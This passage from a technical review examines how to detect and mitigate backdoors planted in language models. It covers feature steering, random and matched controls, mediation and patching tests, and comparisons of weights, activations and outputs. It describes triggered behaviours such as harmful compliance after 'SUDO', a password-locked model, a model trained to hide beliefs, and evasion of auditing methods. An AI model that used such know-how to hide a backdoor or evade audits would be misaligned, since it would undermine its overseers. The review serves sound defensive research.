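| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
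| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that different backdoors share a mechanism. The best evidence is that steering feature F33881 reduced the success of the fine-tuned sentiment attack by 96%, the country attack by 79% and the refusal attack by 44%, although the team had selected the feature without using any of these attacks. Steering feature F25828 stopped the refusal attack completely.

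However, the two tests rarely agree. Only 4 of the 35 combinations reach 50% on both, and only one of those, F33881 on the fine-tuned sentiment attack, involves a backdoor that the team had held back. F3459 produced that attack's behaviour on 89% of clean prompts but did nothing to stop it on triggered ones. So no single feature turns all seven backdoors on and off, and an auditor who tested only one direction would be misled about most of these features.

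The induction rates for sentiment are also weaker evidence than they appear. All five features produced the fine-tuned attack's wrong label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts. But a task with two possible answers is easy to disrupt, and a model pushed into always answering "negative" would score 100% if "negative" were the target. Mahmoud and colleagues built a general direction for misaligned behaviour from 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to reviews, such as whether the model is trustworthy. Adding this direction still produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, while subtracting it reduced the attacks by less than 4%.

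### The password and other exceptions

Password-locking reverses the usual arrangement, because the model answers normally when the trigger, a password, is present and shows the unwanted behaviour when it is absent. "Induction" in that column therefore means the model started answering without the password. Four of the five features caused this on 83% to 100% of prompts. Subtracting features when the password was present had no effect, so the model kept answering normally.

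Some of the results have a simpler explanation than the one Mahmoud and colleagues give, which is that the five features switch the model between modes of behaviour. F3459 behaves much like an ordinary feature for complying with requests. Adding it made the model answer harmful requests, give unsafe advice and ignore the missing password, but rarely made it refuse. Subtracting it stopped the jailbreak. A chat model presumably has such a feature before anyone plants a backdoor in it.

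Steering in the wrong direction may explain some of the zeros. The team ranked features by the size of their shift, whether up or down, but always subtracted them to test mitigation. If a backdoor had weakened a feature, subtracting it would push the model further in the same direction. The correct test would be to add the feature back, as in the GPT-4o experiment with the assistant persona. The paper does not give the direction of each shift, so readers cannot tell which zeros this affects.

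Transfer to the weight-edited backdoor was weak. F33881 reduced that attack by 42%, and no other feature reduced it by more than 22%. None of the five shared features reliably controlled an inductive backdoor, in which a model extends a pattern from its training data to new subjects. The team trained Qwen3-8B on food prompts that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from other countries. When asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Israel's Mossad. A new comparison of the two models identified two features that did reliably control this bias, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. An auditor who reused a list of features from earlier backdoors would have missed them.

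A steering direction computed without a dictionary did about as well as any single feature. For one source backdoor, the team subtracted the average activation on clean prompts from the average on triggered prompts, then used the difference to steer the other backdoors. On the six backdoors with results for both methods, feature F33881 beat this direction at mitigation in four and at induction in two. The claim that features give stronger control depends on picking the best of five features for each backdoor, which an auditor could do only after seeing the results.

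Mahmoud and colleagues report no random-feature control in either the main text or the appendices. They also don't report the steering strengths, the layer they steered, whether the steered answers were coherent, or how often each behaviour occurred on clean prompts without steering. Without that baseline, the second number in each cell is a raw rate, not an increase. Some of the mitigation may also have come from steering garbling the answers, since a garbled answer would not count as a harmful reply, a refusal or the "watching" message. Garbling is unlikely to explain all of the mitigation, because steering the same features left several other attacks working.

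The team also tested the features during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the activations while a model trains, so the model has to learn without them. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success of the jailbreak from 95% to 3% and the country attack from 89% to 2%. It hardly helped against the country attack in Gemma 3 4B, where success fell from 32% to 29%. On the five other models, scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same on average. The drops in attack success are good evidence that the directions help some backdoors to form, but only whoever runs the training can use this method as a defence. It cannot be applied to a downloaded model.

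### A classifier for prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect triggered prompts from the strengths of the jailbreak backdoor's top ten features, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

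The classifier's average score was 0.784 for Qwen3-8B and ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 across six models. The Qwen3-8B average includes the jailbreak the classifier was trained on and excludes the weight-edited backdoor, where it scored 0.523. Its average over the six backdoors other than the jailbreak is 0.72. Even 0.784 is modest for a monitor. If the classifier's outputs for clean and triggered prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of clean prompts would catch only about 30% of triggered ones.

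The test sets contain 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor, so these scores measure how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones. They do not measure how often it would flag a model with no backdoor, although one of the paper's captions describes them as separating clean from compromised models.

The team found the features by running triggered prompts through models whose backdoors it had planted, so this is not blind detection either. An auditor who doesn't know the suspect model's trigger could still plant several known backdoors in the same base model, find the features they share, and add those features to the suspect model on ordinary prompts. On the four held-out backdoors, however, adding a feature produced the behaviour on more than half of clean prompts only for the country and fine-tuned sentiment attacks. The auditor would also have to include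 the right kind of prompt, such as reviews to classify, and notice that the answers were wrong.

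## Controls that a steering result needs

If an auditor strengthens a candidate feature and the suspect model starts writing hateful text, the backdoor may work through that feature. But a feature for hatred might make any model write hateful text, and a strong enough push in any direction disturbs a model. If removing the feature changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or other features may serve the same function.

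### Steering the base model as well

The base model has no backdoor, so the auditor can steer it with the same direction at the same strength. If only the suspect model shows the behaviour, fine-tuning has probably changed how the model responds to that direction, which is good evidence for the candidate. If both models show it, there are two readings:

- The feature is an ordinary ability that the backdoor does not use. It stands for hatred in both models, and fine-tuning changed it for some unrelated reason.
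- The backdoor uses an ability that the base model already had. Fine-tuning taught the suspect model to switch the feature on when the trigger appears.

The same ambiguity arises when Kassem and colleagues steer base models with features from their Delta-Crosscoder.

Research on the Gaperon models, whose triggers switch the output language, supports the second reading. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* located the attention heads (the parallel units in a layer's attention part) that process the trigger and compared them with the heads that normally encode the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the model. For two groups of ten heads, that would mean three to six in common.

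Antoun and colleagues summarise a later analysis of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's three words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language classifiers miss, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French. So this backdoor seems to have a new part that recognises the trigger and carries the signal, and an old part that writes French. In a model without the backdoor, steering would probably work with features from the old part and fail with features from the new one. (Nobody can run that comparison on Gaperon, because its developers planted the triggers during pre-training.)

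A positive steering result in the base model does not show whether the feature is part of a backdoor. The auditor still has to test whether the trigger raises the feature's activation in the suspect model.

### Pushing in a random direction

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to the activations of open-weight chat models and gave them 100 harmful requests. According to the revised version, this raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13% (the first version gave 2% to 27%). Dictionary features for harmless concepts had a comparable effect, and one of the most effective stood for "brand identity". The grader had instructions to count nonsense as safe, so the harmful answers were not just garbled text.

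Chance alignment with the model's refusal direction is unlikely to explain the effect of a random push. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$ in size, so the push hardly moves the activation along the refusal direction.

Korznikov's team used strong pushes, though, 0.75 to 2 times as long as a typical activation, while Wang and colleagues never went above 0.75 in GPT-4o. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the activation, so a push of relative length $c$ turns the activation by about $\arctan c$, which is 37 degrees at 0.75 and 63 degrees at 2. Random steering may do much less at lower strengths, so an auditor should measure its effect at the strength used for the candidate.

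The random-direction control matters most when the backdoor removes a restraint. Steering in a random direction is very unlikely to make a model write "I hate you" fifty times, but it can make a model comply with a harmful request. For the jailbreak backdoor studied by Mahmoud and colleagues, the five shared features had induction rates from 2% to 72%, and a random direction might well have matched the lowest.

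### What a random control has to match

The simplest control has the same length as the steering vector. For a push of $\alpha d$, the auditor draws a vector $g$ of random numbers from a bell curve and adds

$$r=\lVert\alpha d\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, because later layers may respond much more to a feature's direction than to a random one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds two stricter controls in its test of contrastive activation addition, which steers with the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. One control computes that difference after shuffling the examples' labels. The other uses directions that change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions moved behaviour the intended way by 0.124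 on average on the study's scale, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero, so disruption alone explained almost none of the effect.

Comparisons between methods also need matched steering strengths. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues that beating a dictionary-free method at some default strength is not convincing evidence for a feature.

Random features from the same dictionary are another useful control, since they are also directions that the model uses. If the auditor clamps the candidate feature to zero, the random features have to be active on the same prompts. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and clamping an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so almost any active candidate would seem to have an unusually large effect compared with random features chosen without this check.

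The number of controls needed depends on their purpose. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and subtracts their effect from that of the real one. Five were enough for this because one of its main results, 4.94 on a standardised scale, only ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five. But five are too few to show that a direction's effect is unusual, since an unrelated direction has a one in six chance of beating all of them. If the auditor steers with 1,000 features and reports the best, the fair comparison is with the best of 1,000 random features.

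Unrelated vectors can have large effects. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release to weaken features related to evaluations. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes gave more misaligned answers. It may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, but steering that weakens its restraints could produce the same result. The news site gentic.news reports on a replication with the open-weight model GLM-5, in which steering vectors on unrelated subjects, such as where to place a shelf, changed the rate of blackmail as much as vectors about evaluations did. The site concludes that this undermines random vectors as a neutral control. Such vectors are still useful because they show how large an effect unrelated steering can have, and a candidate vector fails the test if its effect is no larger.

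### Dose curves and coherence checks

Steering at a single strength can give the wrong idea of what a feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the chat model Qwen3-1.7B at five strengths. For two of the model's features, the table gives the share of answers that had the expected wording.

| Feature, by its label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
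|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer: answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Humans creating art: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |

The art feature behaves roughly as a cause should, since higher strengths produce more of the behaviour until the text begins to deteriorate. Strengthening the disclaimer feature, however, reduced disclaimers. At +500, the model replaced "I am a language model" with musings about contemplation and the nature of thought. A third feature, for metaphysical questions, also seemed to lose its effect at +1000, but 89% of the answers at that strength were word loops or strings of random tokens. An auditor who tried only +1000 would have learned little about the disclaimer feature or the metaphysical one.

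The usual coherence checks, which look for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the answers produced with the disclaimer feature at +500, even though their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the voice changed without this loss of variety. Weakening a similar feature cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and made the model write every answer as "we". A coherence check for a backdoor audit should therefore measure how varied the vocabulary is, and somebody should read a sample of the answers.

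Steering can also reduce ordinary ability while the text still reads well. In earlier tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a range of strengths, from −5 to 5 on its scale, in which none of 29 features significantly affected scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Outside such a range, the damage can grow quickly. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports what happened when its researchers clamped a single refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini:

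| Clamped strength | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate on unsafe requests by five points but lowered the general knowledge score by 23 points. The model never refused a question on the knowledge test, so the lower score reflects a loss of ability. A feature can therefore control refusals and still be a poor tool for repairing a model.

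### When removing one feature changes nothing

A backdoor spread over several features can still work after any one of them is removed. Suppose a trigger raises three features to strength 3 each, and the behaviour appears whenever their total exceeds 4. Removing one feature leaves a total of 6, so the behaviour continues, while removing two leaves 3 and stops it. Setting any one of the three to 5 on a clean prompt also produces the behaviour. An auditor who only removed features one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three contributes to the backdoor.

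The control for this error is group ablation, in which the auditor removes larger and larger groups of candidates. It is needed because several features can redundantly support the same behaviour. Bricken's team had to clamp between 10 and 200 features to stop the sleeper agent's "I hate you" behaviour. Redundancy was milder in the Gaperon models. Removing the best single feature at layer 15 reduced the French answers by 67 percentage points, and removing all ten candidates reduced them by 79. For German, the reductions were 90 and 92 points. At layer 26, removing the group reduced the French answers by only 6 points, while removing one feature reduced them by 17, so auditors should try single features as well as groups.

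Removing more features does more damage to the model, which can be mistaken for mitigation. If the auditor subtracts $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, their sum is $\sqrt n$ times as long as one of them, so subtracting ten features shifts the activations about three times as far as subtracting one. The control should subtract a group of unrelated features whose sum has the same length.

As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder, while the model answered six prompts, including ordinary requests for a soup recipe and for instructions on changing a tyre. Suppressing all three features together sometimes produced a recipe's layout filled with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+", but suppressing any one of them at the same setting left the ordinary tasks intact.

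| What they suppressed or added | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| Five other groups of three features, matched in total length | 0 of 360 |
| Fifty random directions, matched in effect on the activation's length and angle | 6 of 2,400 |

This particular failure is specific to the three features, although it occurred in only a tenth of the answers. Damage in general is not specific to them, since suppressing the other groups made between 8% and 54% of the answers degenerate by the standard check, compared with 4% for the original three. An auditor who stopped a backdoor by removing a group of features, but ran no such control, could not tell whether those features mattered or whether removing any similar group would have worked.

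It also helps to record what replaces the hidden behaviour. Antoun's team trained two dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer and used each to remove the French trigger's features. With the smaller dictionary, 89% of the answers were then in English, so the model mostly went back to normal. With the larger one, French answers fell from 89% to 28%, but only 47% were in English. About a quarter were in neither language, so the 61-point drop overstates how well the removal restored normal behaviour.

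### Following the trigger through the feature

A mediation test checks whether the trigger acts through the feature. If it does, the trigger should raise the feature's activation, blocking the feature should stop the behaviour, and restoring the feature should bring the behaviour back. For the restoration step, the auditor breaks the backdoor at an earlier point, for instance by removing the attention heads that attend to the trigger, and then restores only the feature. This is necessary because undoing the block would trivially bring the behaviour back.

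In a hypothetical "I hate you" model, features A and B both represent hatred, but the backdoor uses only A.

| Run | Strength of A | "I hate you" | Strength of B | "I hate you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Clean prompt, feature set to 6 | 6 | 80% | 6 | 85% |
| Triggered prompt | 6 | 95% | 0 | 95% |
| Triggered prompt, feature held at 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 95% |
| Triggered prompt, trigger-reading heads removed | 0 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
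| The same, feature returned to its triggered strength | 6 | 88% | 0 | 4% |

Both features pass the ordinary steering test in the second row, and B does slightly better. Steering with either one might also work in the base model. But the trigger never raises B's activation, so the first reading of a positive base-model result applies to B and the second applies to A.

The size of each change shows how much of the trigger's effect passes through A. The trigger raises the rate by 94 points, from 1% to 95%. Holding A at zero removes 85 of those points, or about 90%. Removing the heads lowers the rate by 91 points, and restoring A recovers 84 of them, or 92%. The rest of the effect may pass through other features.

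The test uses strengths that the feature reaches by itself, so it exposes B, which can produce hatred at strength 6 but never reaches that strength. If a feature is normally active on clean prompts, the auditor should hold it at its strength on those prompts, because setting it to zero would also remove its ordinary function. When several features can substitute for one another, the auditor has to block and restore them as a group. Every blocked or restored run also needs the random controls described above.

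### Activation patching and a known illusion

Activation patching allows such tests without a dictionary. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the trigger, copies part of the activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour transfers too. The copied values occurred in an actual run, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a steering strength.

Patching only one direction of an activation can suggest a cause that isn't there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this happens only when the direction combines two parts. One varies with the trigger but has no effect on later layers, and the other is dormant, meaning it could affect later layers but normally stays constant.

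A small example shows the effect. Suppose that an MLP's output has two numbers $(u,w)$. The trigger raises $u$ from 0 to 2, but later layers ignore $u$. They would produce the behaviour if $w$ reached 1, but $w$ is 0 on every prompt, and the real backdoor runs through another part of the model. The researcher patches the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the triggered run into the clean one:

$$(0,0)+\big[(2,0)\cdot v-(0,0)\cdot v\big]\,v=\sqrt2\,v=(1,1).$$

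Now $w$ is 1 and the behaviour appears, although $w$ was 0 in both runs. Patching $u$ alone gives $(2,0)$, patching $w$ alone gives $(0,0)$, and neither has any effect. Using more directions does not prevent this, because the same illusion can occur in larger subspaces.

How often this matters in practice is debatable. Measured directions are never exact, so even a real feature's direction may include a part that does not affect later layers, and rejecting every such direction would discard good explanations. A better test is whether the part that does affect later layers changes when the trigger appears, which it does not in the example.

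### *Backdoor Attribution*

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined patching, removal and steering on three backdoors planted by fine-tuning in each of two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One backdoor makes the model label world news as sport, another makes it refuse every request when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO".

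They worked with attention heads, not dictionary features. For each head, they averaged its output $\bar a$ at the last token of triggered prompts. They then put this average into the model's run on a clean prompt $x$ and measured how much more likely the planted answer $y'$ became:

$$\text{effect}=P(y'\mid x,\,a=\bar a)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long and short answers are comparable. Most heads had almost no effect, but the strongest one for Llama's refusal backdoor raised this average by about 20 percentage points.

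The team tested the top heads in two ways. They removed up to 32 of them, about 3% of the total, from triggered runs. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 to make a "backdoor vector", which they added to clean runs or subtracted from triggered ones at the last token of a single layer. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, and the vector results are from the best layer. Bracketed numbers are for vectors built from 32 randomly chosen heads, averaged over ten draws.

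| Backdoor | Triggered, with 0 / 8 / 32 heads removed | Clean, vector added | Triggered, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100 / 95 / 10 | 48 (2) | 2 (92) |
| Llama, refusal | 100 / 99 / 70 | 66 (1) | 5 (90) |
| Llama, harmful requests | 76 / 12 / 4 | 85 (7) | 0 (71) |
| Qwen, news label | 92 / 85 / 31 | 100 (1) | 0 (90) |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 / 88 / 91 | 48 (4) | 25 (93) |
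| Qwen, harmful requests | 79 / 77 / 54 | 27 (1) | 56 (73) |

Removing eight attention heads had little effect on five of the six backdoors, which shows redundancy among the heads. The paper's summary says that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack's success by over 90%, but that holds for only two of the six, Llama's news-label and harmful-request backdoors. Qwen's refusal backdoor was nearly as strong with 32 heads removed as with none.

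The vectors did much better, and the comparison with random vectors makes their results more convincing. The backdoor vector clearly beat the random vectors in both directions in all six cases, though by only 17 points for suppressing harmful requests in Qwen. Adding the backdoor vector to clean prompts also resembles the restoration step of a mediation test, because the vector's strength comes from what the heads produce on triggered prompts.

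The control could be stricter. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they matched the lengths of the random vectors to that of the real one, and heads selected for their large effect may also have larger outputs. They also averaged the heads' outputs on triggered prompts without subtracting the average on clean ones, so the vector includes whatever the heads output on every prompt, with or without the trigger. Steering with a vector from the same 32 heads on clean prompts would show how much of the effect comes from that shared part.

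Attack success rates alone also don't show how well the model works after the intervention. If an evaluation counts only occurrences of the planted answer, even a model that refuses in different words will seem to have recovered. Testing ordinary ability after each removal or subtraction would show whether it had. The method also starts from triggered prompts, so an auditor can use it only after finding the trigger.

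## Cross-checks that use no features, and the search for the trigger

Most of the tests so far depend on a feature dictionary, so a fault in the dictionary can affect all of them. An auditor can get more independent evidence by comparing the suspect model with its base model without learning any features, or by searching for the trigger itself.

### Averaging the activations

The Activation Difference Lens comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, who use the shift that a narrow fine-tune causes even on unrelated text. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts $x_n$ and averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

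$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,5 .$$

They then turned each average vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the vector, as if it had already reached the last layer. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out. The team also used the vector to steer the fine-tuned model. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving Qwen model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

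To test whether this helps an auditor, they gave the results to a language-model agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. A grader scored its description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The agent got at least roughly the right subject, a score of 2 or more, for 91% of the 33 model organisms. An agent without the lens did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Both agents got the details right less often. The agent with the lens scored 4 or more on 30% of the organisms, and the other agent on 1%.

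Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this on three models by resetting the shifted direction to the base model's value. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning text in all three models and better on ordinary web text in two.

Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. None of the 33 organisms had a backdoor with a trigger, but training data for such a backdoor usually includes many normal answers, which may weaken the trace in the same way.

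### From probes to weight directions

Anthropic tried a simpler method on its sleeper agents in 2024. It subtracted a model's activations on one sentence from those on a contrasting sentence and used the difference as a linear probe, scoring each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the sentence pair contained no information about the trigger. Anthropic suspected that this clean separation might be an artefact.

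A later test on another kind of backdoor was less successful. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examined a model that complies with harmful requests only when they contain a trigger. One probe, built from a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

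Zhong and Raghunathan took their directions from the weights instead. They subtracted the base model's weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term describes one change. When the matrix's input matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model writes an extra vector along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets its size. For example,

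$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&4\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=5\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

means that whenever the third input is 1, the fine-tuned model adds $(4,3)$ to the residual stream. If a backdoor makes a model write about whales, one of the largest $u_i$ should point towards whales.

They kept the top 20 directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. Their monitor records the range of cosines between activations and each direction on ordinary traffic, and flags any prompt with a cosine outside its range. The chance that the latest of $n$ harmless prompts sets a new maximum or minimum along one direction is $2/n$, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 prompts. The measured rates were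 all below 1%.

According to the paper's summary, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions across nine setups, but the paper's table lists 67% for one of them. The researchers attribute the lower rate to that backdoor's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and also appeared in the ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

For an audit before deployment, the directions matter more than the monitor. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three published models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the transcripts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B used them in 6%.

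If no transcript contains the trigger, this audit will not find it at the extremes. The audit can also miss fine-tuning content that leaves no visible direction. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples sampled from the fine-tuning data of the third model, OLMo 7B, but none of the model's directions concerned politics.

### Comparing the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the two models' outputs. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each context $x$, they compute

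$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

and note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and rank each token by how often it makes the top 100.

Logits can reveal changes that never show up in the text a model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in ten million. The model will still almost never write the word, but the word's logit has gone up by about $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which may be enough to put it among the top 100 tokens at most positions.

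Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test, adding up to two unrelated texts to the training data for every fine-tuning example. At every ratio, their method found more relevant words and helped an agent describe the fine-tuning better than the Activation Difference Lens did.

They also tried it on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass over ordinary text produced words related to at least a third of the claims. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one claim is about code in that programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another claim is that reward models favour recipes containing it. These two words are very unlikely to match a claim by chance, though words such as "Tech" and "math" could.

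The choice of text affected which tokens appeared. One claim concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text. Guesses about the trigger are therefore worth mixing into the text here too. The lists can also contain fine-tuning artefacts. In another model, one group of boosted tokens was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

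### The three methods on the same backdoors

To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran each one on their five backdoors (one trained in two ways) and converted every result into a ranked list of words. They scored each method by the rank of the highest-placed word that named the hidden behaviour.

They also improved the translation into words. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if later layers left it alone, but those layers can rotate it and mix it with other information. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer:

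$$s(u)=W_U\,\text{norm}\left(J_\ell\,u\right).$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and $s(u)$ contains one score per token. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. The J++-lens estimates $J_\ell$ with less noise by averaging separately over eight groups of similar activations and giving little or negative weight to groups whose readings make no sense.

Each cell below gives the position for the ordinary backdoor, then the position for a version that works equally well on triggered prompts but leaves almost no trace of the behaviour on ordinary text.

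| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 2 / 368 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Harmful requests, full | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 895 / 382 |
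| Whales, classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 40 / 2,694 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Given the matched controls, seven of these hits are clear, the two for the LoRA model trained on harmful requests don't count, and the two for its fully retrained version are doubtful.

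On ordinary backdoors, comparing outputs worked about as well as comparing weights whenever the behaviour had a distinctive word. The «DEPLOY-7» model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, yet "whale" topped the list. In the versions without a trace, the output and activation comparisons missed every behaviour they had previously found, while the weight comparison was unaffected. An attacker who anticipates either kind of comparison can defeat it, so an auditor should use both.

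The comparison put the Activation Difference Lens at a disadvantage, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent. An agent that saw "hated" and "hateful" on a list might have guessed the behaviour even if "hate" ranked low. The score also counts only a few chosen words, the same ones that the traceless versions hid, so other words may have stayed visible. But a real auditor has no such list and has to spot the suspicious word unaided.

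Between 20% and 50% of the training rows in these models were poisoned, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker could hide 250 of them among 100,000 useful ones, a share of 0.25%. The largest weight changes would then come mostly from the useful examples, and the backdoor could rank below the directions the method keeps.

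A second method provides stronger evidence for a candidate feature when it has less in common with the method that found it. A crosscoder trained on ordinary text, the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining can all miss the same backdoor, because each can detect a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text. Analysing the weight difference requires no text, so its agreement is more informative. If a candidate feature fires on whales and "whale" also tops the list from the weight difference, the feature is probably not an artefact of the dictionary. However, agreement between methods cannot rule out that somebody openly fine-tuned the model to talk about whales.

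### Why a trigger is the best confirmation

If the auditor finds a string that makes the suspect model misbehave, nobody has to alter its activations. There is no steering strength to choose and no risk that the steering itself caused the behaviour. The base model provides the comparison. If $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, with the string $T$ or without it, the effect specific to the suspect is

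$$\left(r^{\text{suspect}}_{T}-r^{\text{suspect}}_{\text{none}}\right)-\left(r^{\text{base}}_{T}-r^{\text{base}}_{\text{none}}\right).$$

A general-purpose jailbreak that raises compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 60% in both the suspect and base models scores zero, because the score is the suspect's increase minus the base model's. A trigger that raises compliance from 0% to 95% in the suspect and has no effect on the base model scores 95 points.

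With a trigger in hand, the auditor can also run the mitigation and mediation tests on the candidate feature, which need triggered prompts.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. During training, such a matrix changes by a sum of terms $g_p h_p^{\top}$, one for each token position $p$, where $h_p$ is the matrix's input activation and $g_p$ is the error signal. The directions that the changed matrix responds to most are therefore built from activations in the training data. If the answer depended on the trigger, the trigger's activation should contribute strongly to those directions.

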